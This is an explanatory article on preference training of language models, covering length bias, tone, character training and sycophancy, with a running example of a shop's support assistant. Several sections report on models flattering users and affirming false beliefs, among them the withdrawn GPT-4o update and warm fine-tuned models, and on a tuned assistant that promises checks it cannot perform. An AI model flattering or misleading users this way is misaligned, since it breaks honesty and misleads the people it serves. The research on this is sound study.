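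Liu and colleagues' mathematical argument is weaker. They calculate how much the loss changes with each answer's probability and find that it is more sensitive to the less likely answer, which is usually the longer one. But the same small change in probability is proportionally much larger for an unlikely answer. DPO's update works through log-probabilities, which measure proportional change, and on that scale it pushes the chosen answer up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The difference in sensitivity comes from the number of tokens in each answer.

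Changing the training objective can change the length of the answers even when the preference pairs stay the same. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that balances the updates to the chosen and rejected answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the balanced version gave shorter answers in 12 of 16 combinations of learning rate and β, and had a higher length-controlled win rate in 13. Its uncorrected win rate was higher in only nine, so part of its advantage appears only after correcting for length.

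### Changing the pairs

The most direct remedy is to train on pairs whose two answers are about equally long, so that the labels carry almost no information about length. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, training on pairs with equal numbers of bold headings barely changed the model's use of headings. Length-matched pairs should similarly stop preference training from making answers longer, but they won't make an already wordy model more concise.

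Ettinger and colleagues filtered the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct to limit how much longer a chosen answer could be than the rejected one. They accepted a lower benchmark score to get more concise answers. Even so, DPO greatly improved the model's length-controlled win rate. YapBench can't show how well the filter worked, because it includes only the Think version of Olmo 3, which came 67th with a score of 530.5.

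To shorten some answers but not all, the shop needs some pairs where the shorter answer wins and some where the longer one does. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) tests a mixture with equal numbers of each. The researchers trained models to describe images in a requested style, using SFT and then DPO on these pairs. The 32B model met the length requirement in 97.4% of its descriptions but met all the requirements at once in only 61.5%.

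In that study, the prompt specified the style, but a shop wants its model to adjust the length of its answers without being told. The preferred length in the shop's preference pairs would therefore have to depend on the question, with the shorter answer preferred for a question about a delivery upgrade but not for one about a return from abroad.

### Changing the DPO loss

Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log ratio by its number of tokens before comparing the two answers. In the earlier example, the 400-token and 100-token answers would each gain 0.01, so the first would no longer count four times as much as the second. Because the numbers are much smaller, β has to be larger. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* uses a β of 5 for an OLMo 2 model, while 0.1 is common in standard DPO.

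Tülu 3's developers also used length-normalised DPO, but it doesn't guarantee short answers, since the one Lambert prints still became much longer. If the chosen answers in the data are longer, the loss still trains the model towards what they have in common. Dividing by length only stops the number of tokens from amplifying that effect.

Liu and colleagues make a more limited change, reducing the influence of only the longer answer's extra tokens. If one answer has 400 tokens and the other has 100, the first 100 tokens of each count fully. The contribution of the remaining 300 tokens is multiplied by α, a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a gain of 0.01 per token gives the longer answer a total of 2.5 instead of 4. With α at 0, the extra tokens don't count.

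In tests on base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, this method produced answers 10 to 40% shorter than standard DPO did, and the models did better on general chat benchmarks. More capable models were already less sensitive to length. All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be smaller on current ones. The method can also discard useful information when a long answer is better because of its ending.

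A model can also learn length from pairs it already ranks correctly. *AMaPO* stops training on such pairs, and its answers were up to 203 tokens shorter than those of SimPO, another variant of DPO. When the researchers kept training on those pairs, the model's answers became much longer. They suggest that after the model had learned which answer was better, it kept learning features of the chosen answers, including their length.

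### Length control in reinforcement learning

A team using RLHF can correct the reward model for length before training. Fein and colleagues compared the reward model's internal activity on long and short correct answers to find a direction that represents length. They then removed that direction before the model calculated its score. To test this, they had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to every question. Average accuracy on the maths problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval prompts improved for four of the five reward models.

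The alternative is to keep the reward model and change the reward. Much of current reinforcement learning uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a similar method. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. The simplest way to control length is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Li and colleagues found that this consistently harmed answer quality, whatever the size of the penalty. The model could always raise its reward by writing less, even if the answer was bad.

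NVIDIA used a relative length penalty for Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer gained or lost points based on where its length fell between the shortest and the longest, with the adjustments in each group adding up to zero. For four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 500 tokens, the adjustments would be about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28, added to quality scores that range from roughly 1 to 5. The shortest answer could get another 0.5 points, but only if its quality was in the top fifth of the group.

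Verbosity fell by 30% during NVIDIA's training without a loss of accuracy. Most of the growth in length that NVIDIA wanted to stop was in the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The reward model was given only the final answers, so it couldn't directly reward longer reasoning, but the model had learned that more reasoning led to better scores. Shorter reasoning saves money and waiting time, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the reply that a customer reads.

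Reward rescaling, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

new reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

They set α to 0.33. Halving a good answer of average length, with a reward of 0.9, raises its new reward by about 0.10. Halving a bad answer of the same length, with a reward of 0.1, adds only 0.01. The model therefore can't gain much by writing short, bad answers.

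They trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, so the lengths below cover only the answers users would read. The scores come from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, with an LLM judge grading the answers.

| Training | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| GRPO with reward rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 |

On AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO nearly tripled the length of the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers, and the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. With rescaling, the answers grew by about a sixth and the score rose to 44.1, so at least some of the text ordinary GRPO added was evidently padding.

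Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, dispute the claim that rescaling has no downside. They point out that training compares each answer with its group, so a length bonus for one answer can harm another. Suppose four answers have quality rewards of 0.45, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, with an average of 0.495. If the first gets a 0.04 bonus for being short, the average rises to 0.505. The answer with 0.50 drops below average, so training discourages it, although its quality and length haven't changed.

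Li and colleagues' formula reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of stored groups of answers, but for only 0.3% when the same quality scores were converted to passes and fails. Rescaling therefore seems safer for maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, than for open-ended requests, where answers can differ slightly in quality.

Weng and colleagues' own method first decides from quality alone which answers to reinforce. It then gives a bonus to the shorter ones among them, and the bonus is larger when those answers are close in quality. They compared it with reward rescaling and NVIDIA's method on three tests of instruction following and writing:

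| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | GLM-4.7-Flash tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| Reward rescaling | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| NVIDIA's method | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| Weng and colleagues' method | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

All three methods produced output about a third shorter than training on quality alone did. Weng and colleagues' method kept 98 to 102% of the improvement in the average score, while the other two kept 68 to 76%.

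The lengths in this comparison include reasoning, which may explain part of the disagreement with Li and colleagues. Padding in a finished answer is often safe to remove, but a model may need some of its reasoning to reach a good answer. The researchers also ran the competing methods themselves, and a team that knows a method well can often get better results from it.

Training on quality alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score on IFBench, a test of precise instructions, from 53.0 to 40.1. Length control didn't solve this problem, as Weng and colleagues' method lowered the score slightly more, to 39.0. The average scores hide these drops, and the large gains all came from the two tests with an LLM judge. If the shop needs its model to follow exact rules, it should test that separately.

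### Shorter but overconfident

A length penalty can shorten answers but still make the model worse. Lamparth and colleagues showed this in May 2026 by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every token. They did four runs at each of three penalty levels. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 at the highest penalty.

Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a team that checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked. Without the penalty, the same training left accuracy and confidence at their original levels.

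A reward model may give higher scores for features that have little to do with quality, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. If developers reduce the reward for one of these, training can push the language model towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words, and reward models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

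A length penalty may also remove useful words. Borisov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, which found that models write more when they are uncertain. If so, some long answers contain the only visible sign that the model might be wrong. The shop's model, for example, might learn to say "Yes" when it should say "Yes, until we pack it". Short answers can also be flattering. Lamparth and colleagues asked eight models about posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

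Checking the reward model on a fixed set of answers won't reveal this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can give identical results for a correction that works, one that overcorrects and one that creates a new bias. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer, because training moves the language model towards answers that the test set may not represent.

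An earlier correction for length bias reduced the average correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. But within individual prompts, where a reward model chooses between answers to the same question, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction.

The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of the methods, including Fein and colleagues' correction, although it helped with four of the five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training from at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

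Their own experiment used one small model and the simplest type of penalty, which Li and colleagues had already found harmful. It doesn't show that reward rescaling or concise preference pairs would have the same effect. A team that uses either method can easily run the same checks by asking the old and new models questions with known answers and counting the confident mistakes.

### Taking length out of the win rate

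Judges that favour long answers distort evaluation as well as training. AlpacaEval originally reported uncorrected win rates, so developers could improve their scores by making their models write more. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the score would be if both answers were equally long.

As *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the procedure, the judge compares answers to 805 prompts, with the order of the two answers randomised. A program then fits a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form:

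P(win) = σ(effect of the model + effect of the prompt + effect of the length difference)

The program sets the length effect to zero, recalculates the probability for each prompt and averages the results. If the other two effects add up to 0 and the extra length contributes 0.6, the model's predicted chance of winning is 65%. Removing the length effect lowers it to 50%.

The correction brings AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to Arena's, which is based on the judgments of real users. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), it raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.93 to 0.98 and made it much harder for models to gain points by writing more.

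The regression behind a length-controlled win rate estimates the effect of length for each model from that model's own results, so the correction doesn't simply subtract points from wordy models. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), it raised the win rate of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO from 39.5% to 41.8%, but lowered that of a Gemma 2 model from 70.4% to 66.9%, even though their answers averaged almost the same length, at 1,909 and 1,900 characters. Readers can't infer the length of answers from a length-controlled win rate, so a team that cares about brevity should also report the average length.

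The correction also treats any advantage that comes with length as a bias, but a longer answer sometimes wins because it contains more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides what makes an answer win into its general desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information in it, which usually does. Borisov and colleagues summarise the paper as concluding that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If that is right, setting the length effect to zero can hide a real advantage.

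The paper proposes comparing answers of similar length instead. The researchers had GPT-4 write five sets of reference answers, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and a judge compares each new answer with a reference from the same range. A 150-word answer is therefore compared with another short answer, so neither can win by being several times as long.

Information isn't always useful to the reader. A general-purpose judge might give the shop's long delivery answer credit for suggesting that the customer contact the courier. The shop could avoid this by giving its labellers a list of the facts a customer needs, which here are the deadline, where to tap and the extra charge. The labellers would then know what makes an answer complete and wouldn't reward anything beyond that.

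## Can preference data set the tone without teaching flattery?

Preference data can give a model a lasting tone, but it can also teach flattery, because people often like answers that agree with them. Training can easily fail to separate kindness from agreement, since kind answers and agreeable answers use many of the same words.

Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "You've packed my lamp, but I can still upgrade the delivery, right? It's my daughter's birthday on Friday." The shop doesn't allow delivery changes after packing. The assistant could reply warmly but falsely, "Of course! What a thoughtful present", or give the correct answer coldly, "No. Too late". The shop wants a reply that is both warm and true, such as "I'm sorry, we can't change delivery once we've packed an order. I hope the lamp gets there in time for her birthday."

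### What raters can see

Two raters are unlikely to apply a word such as "friendly" or "professional" in the same way. They can agree more easily about features they can point to in the text:

| Feature | More of it | Less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "I hope she loves it." | "We have your order." |
| Formality | "We regret the inconvenience." | "Sorry about that." |
| Directness | "No, we've packed it." | "Orders go through several stages." |
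| Hedging | "It should arrive on Friday." | "It will arrive on Friday." |
| Apology | "I'm so sorry, that's our fault." | "The parcel is late." |
| Emoji | "On its way 🎉" | "On its way." |
| Softened refusal | "I can't change it, but I can cancel it." | "I can't help with that." |

Some of these features also affect what an answer commits the shop to. "It will arrive on Friday" is a promise, and "that's our fault" accepts blame, so raters shouldn't treat hedging and apology as only matters of taste.

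*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. It associates warmth with empathy, words such as "we", informal language and validation. But a reply can validate a parent's worry about a birthday without validating a mistaken belief about delivery.

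### Comparing tone

Tone suits comparison because a question can have many correct answers that differ only in manner. A rater can prefer "Sorry, we've packed it" to "Unfortunately, we are unable to accommodate your request" without a written rule for the choice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested two ways for LLM judges to assess the manner of replies. Two judges agreed on how to rank 88% of pairs when they compared replies directly with a reference, and 75% when they scored each reply's qualities separately.

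Without a shared standard, though, people choose by their own taste, which isn't very stable. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models without knowing which was which. They then ranked the models and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time. Given a participant's profile and conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An LLM judge is therefore a poor guide to a particular customer's taste.

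However, people's tastes overlap. The researchers used DPO to train one version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on everyone's pooled preferences and another that adapted to each participant. Participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original model and the personalized version 5.8 points above it. These ratings cover whole conversations, and part of the gain came from longer answers, but the pooled version achieved most of the personalized version's gain.

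### Training a character

Character training means training a consistent personality into a model. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, into each of three small instruct models.

For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model answered a set of questions in character, with these statements in its system prompt, and its answers became the chosen ones. The small model answered the same questions without the statements, and its answers became the rejected ones. The researchers then trained the small model on these pairs with DPO, which taught it the persona.

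The trained model then generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers used these for SFT to teach details that the original statements left out.

One of the paper's examples shows how the method changes a refusal. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model answered, "I can't help with that." A casual version said it wasn't comfortable helping and suggested asking a healthcare professional, while a caring version gently suggested healthier approaches.

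To test how robust the personas were, the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, then used a separate classifier to try to identify the persona from the answer. Models that had only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes, preserved the persona well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning was the most reliable on average, and the full method did better than DPO alone.

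In another test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second answer. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the classifier recognised the persona in that second answer.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in second answer, DPO only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
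| Persona in second answer, DPO then SFT (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Judged more coherent than with a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| TruthfulQA before training | 45.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |
| TruthfulQA, loving persona | 45.4 | 47.4 | 46.6 |

The coherence results need caution because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also generated the chosen answers. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters.

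They also report that only a deliberately malicious persona notably reduced the models' abilities. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell by about seven points with the loving persona and by nearly as much with one designed to tell hard truths. The other two models' scores changed much less, so how much a persona hurts performance may depend on the model.

In these tests, users pressed the model to drop its tone, which is different from a customer insisting on something false. The same method also trained a sycophant, one of the 11 personas, that "always agrees, heaps praise". If a team's preference pairs contain flattery, character training may make it as hard to remove as any other trait.

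The study didn't compare DPO with SFT on the same chosen answers, but *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* gives some idea of what imitation does. Three models trained by imitation disagreed with users in 53 to 56% of cases that warranted it, more than any other models tested. But they also had the highest rate of unwarranted disagreement, at 12 to 15%, and the quality of their advice fell sharply. The best recipe overall first trained the model to imitate model-written replies that resembled human ones, then used reinforcement learning to improve the quality of its replies.

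A tone taught on one subject will probably affect others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a persona's strength in the training domain often predicts its strength in other domains. If the shop trains only on delivery questions, it should still check the tone of the model's answers about refunds.

### Do raters reward agreement?

The best-known early evidence is from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, in terms of 23 features, then used these to predict which answers raters chose. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

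In the study, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer higher than a plain correction for 95% of 266 misconceptions. But the plain corrections gave no explanation, while the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, though for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. The shop's chosen answers should therefore explain why the user is wrong when they correct a mistake.

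Agreement is also often appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) checked whether the users in three preference datasets were right. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of the site, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

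| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF was therefore deserved. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its users strongly preferred validation when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. It evidently matters a great deal who rates the answers and what they have to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined labels without training models on them, but they point out that even deserved agreement could teach a model that agreeing is rewarded.

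Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF will make this worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the reference model's answers agree with it. For the best model under the RLHF objective, the share after training is:

p′ = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

A is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, B is the same average over the correcting answers, and r is the reward. Agreement becomes more common whenever A is greater than B. If p is 20%, β is 1 and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correcting answer, agreement rises to 40%. With β at 0.5, it rises to 65%. If β is 1 and the corrections score one point higher instead, agreement falls to 8%. Because the formula uses exponentials, a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase agreement even when corrections score better on average.

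To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question that contained a user's mistake. The agreeing answers had a higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had an SFT model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers increased agreement on the questions where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the others. A model trained with RLHF also agreed with false beliefs more often than its SFT version did.

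The *PRISM-X* experiment shows a similar change after DPO. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 scored the two fine-tuned models half a point higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits, even after a correction for length. They rewarded specific, tailored answers more than twice as strongly as sycophancy, so a team can still please people by training a model to give useful details.

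Lambert's doubt about letting people judge answers to their own prompts applies here too. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this practice makes flattery more likely, but they haven't tested it. To be safe, the shop could ask staff to label that conversation instead of asking the customer with the packed lamp.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

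OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and neither account measures the effect of each change.

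OpenAI's standard test results had generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had probably encouraged flattery in training.

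OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and gave more weight to hands-on testing. It said training would put more emphasis on users' long-term satisfaction and explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy.

### Warm examples can have the same effect

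Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher produced a similar fault with SFT alone, so preference labels aren't the only possible cause. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to GPT-4o, on the new replies.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. On plain questions, their error rate was an average of 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. The warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm such beliefs. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than the average for plain questions.

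Emotion made the problem worse. When a message expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points, even if the message contained no false belief. A warm assistant may therefore be especially likely to give a wrong answer to the customer worried about a birthday.

The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, gives a medical example. Most models label the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack as a hoax, but a warmer model might begin by describing coughing as "an interesting response".

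Several further tests support the conclusion that warmth was responsible. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and neutral style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, which is reassuring for teams that want short, plain answers. Differences in length explained little of the effect. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

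The study still doesn't rule out preference training as a partial cause. All five models had already been trained as assistants before the experiment, and that training may have linked warmth with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues list raters' liking for warmth as one possible explanation. Another is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models could learn the link from ordinary human writing. Sharma and colleagues similarly found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

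Instructions to an LLM judge can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". After reinforcement learning with the 20 sets of rules, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 37.9% under neutral rules and 36.9% under rules that rewarded the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A team can avoid some of this by checking its judge's instructions for phrases that reward agreement.

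Information about the user can have a larger effect than that, even without training. When the same researchers put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

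### Pairs that reject a warm but wrong answer

For the packed lamp, the shop could choose the warm, true answer and reject the warm, false one. Since both are warm, training should mostly discourage the false claim. If the shop paired a cold, true answer with a warm, false one, the model might learn to be cold instead.

The shop also needs pairs in which the customer is right. If the warehouse hasn't packed the lamp, the chosen answer should agree with the customer and the rejected one should raise a needless objection. Without these pairs, the model may start contradicting customers who have understood the rule, as the imitation-trained models did in the advice study.

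*DRIFTLENS* (2026) used a related design to stop personal details from distracting a model. Its chosen answers treat irrelevant details about the user as irrelevant, while its rejected answers are vague, evasive or sidetracked by them.

The evidence for such pairs is still limited. Researchers had reduced sycophancy with synthetic training data by 2023, but in 2026 Ibrahim and colleagues still considered it an open question whether examples of warm, honest disagreement could preserve both warmth and accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing preference data according to whether the user is right, but they haven't trained a model on data balanced this way.

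### Separate scores for tone and accuracy

A team that uses RLHF can subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, which is β log(A/B) when A is greater than B. In the example where every agreeing answer scores one point higher, the penalty is one point, and agreement stays at 20%.

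They haven't tested this penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose the best of several answers. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler method, placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the preference model scored. With this request, the model selected truthful answers somewhat more often, but it fell well short of a perfect judge. On the hardest misconceptions, when the original preference model chose among 4,096 answers from a model told to flatter, it picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer.

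Even with separate scores, a high score for warmth can outweigh a low one for accuracy if a team adds them together carelessly. The shop can avoid this by having labellers compare tone only between correct answers, as it did for length.

It should also check tone with more than one judge. In the advice study, the language model Gemma picked the best of 64 replies, and another model, Qwen, scored the same picks. The improvement in quality was 56% as large on Qwen's scores as on Gemma's, but the improvement in manner was only 28% as large, so much of the apparent gain in tone was specific to Gemma's scoring.

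### Checks on false premises

To find flattery, a team can ask the same question with and without a mistaken belief included in it, and count how often the answer changes. Ibrahim and colleagues found flattery this way in all five of their models, while most of the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths hardly changed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which simply stating a wrong opinion led models to agree with it 63.7% of the time on average.

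The test questions should include some from customers who sound certain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14% from users who seemed open to it. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that how certain a user claims to be affects how sycophantic the answer is. For the shop, "You can still upgrade it, I've done it before" is a better test than "Can I still upgrade it?"

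As with LIMA, the loss can be a poor guide to answer quality. In a student project, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) trained a very small model on pairs whose chosen answers were sycophantic. The loss on unseen pairs fell to 0.10, lower than for any of their other datasets, but the model's answers focused on praise and often neglected the question. It won only 26% of 50 comparisons with the base model, whereas the SFT version had won 82%.

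## How do organisations train a model to follow their own voice and rules?

An organisation can train a model on its own staff's comparisons of answers, on customer behaviour such as clicks, or on examples generated from a written policy. It needs its own data because the raters who helped train the general model never saw the organisation's rules.

Two organisations can also want opposite answers to the same question. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents IBM's open-source software for writing such rules and uses a travel assistant as an example. Where alcohol is legal for adults, the assistant can discuss it but must refuse to help minors get beer. Where alcohol is banned, the assistant must not recommend a bar to anyone and should suggest a non-alcoholic drink. If a tourist asks where to drink tonight, a general preference dataset can mark either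 recommending a bar or suggesting a non-alcoholic drink as the better answer, but not both.

*Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024), also from IBM, gives more examples. A bank may forbid its chatbot to mention competitors, and a complaints system has to keep replying when customers swear. According to *ABC Align* (2024), one difficulty is deciding "who the alignment is for".

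### Voice, content policy and facts

House rules cover three kinds of thing, and preference training doesn't suit them equally:

| Kind | Example from the shop | What preference training can do | Other places to put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Short, friendly replies without stock phrases | Teach it well | System prompt, example answers |
| Content policy | Never send customers to the courier | Make breaches rarer | System prompt, filters |
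| Facts about the firm | Customers can change delivery until the warehouse packs the order | Very little | Retrieved documents, order database |

Voice is mostly a matter of tone, which suits comparison.

Content policy covers topics, competitors and legal wording. Training on preference pairs can make a model break these rules less often, but it only changes probabilities, and a rule usually allows no exceptions. Suppose a shop doesn't want its model to send customers to the courier, and training reduces this from 10% of answers to 1%. If the model answers 100,000 questions a month, it would still break the rule 1,000 times a month.

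Preference pairs are a poor way to teach facts because they teach the model which answer won, and the model may learn that answer's tone without learning the fact in it. OpenAI advises against using even SFT to add new knowledge and recommends retrieval, in which the system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Training data also can't include some facts about individual customers, such as whether the warehouse has packed a customer's lamp.

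### Good Vibes Corp

In a 2025 tutorial, OpenAI trains an assistant for Good Vibes Corp, a fictional company that wants energetic, very friendly support. The tutorial uses 500 pairs of answers, each with one friendly answer and one terse one. To get the questions, a script started with ten customer questions and had GPT-4.1 mini write 49 related ones for each.

OpenAI used 400 pairs for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. It ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini for two passes through the training pairs, with β at 0.1. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the replies from 0 to 4 for enthusiasm. A polite reply without obvious enthusiasm scored 2, and a warm one with a single emoji, exclamation mark or upbeat phrase could score 3. The mean score rose from 2.525 to 2.975.

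OpenAI compares a model's replies before and after training, using a customer's question about faster delivery for an order still in processing. The original model wrote that this "depends on the store's policies" and asked for the order number or the name of the store. The tuned model began, "Hi! I'd be happy to help with that." It said "there's a good chance we can upgrade your delivery speed", asked for the order number and said it would check the status.

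The tuned reply is friendlier and speaks for the company, while the original didn't identify the store it represented. But neither model had the store's policy or access to its orders. The original reply was vague but accurate, whereas the tuned one gave the customer unfounded hope and offered a check it couldn't carry out. The judge's instructions rewarded "proactive help" and didn't mention accuracy, so an offer the model couldn't fulfil could raise the score.

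OpenAI also didn't test a friendly system prompt as an alternative to training. Both versions of the model were given the plain instruction "You are a customer-support assistant." The preferred answers used in training came from the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, with a one-sentence friendly prompt. OpenAI's printed example of these answers has four emojis, while the tuned model's reply has none. On this scale, GPT-4.1 mini with the friendly prompt might well have scored higher than the tuned model.

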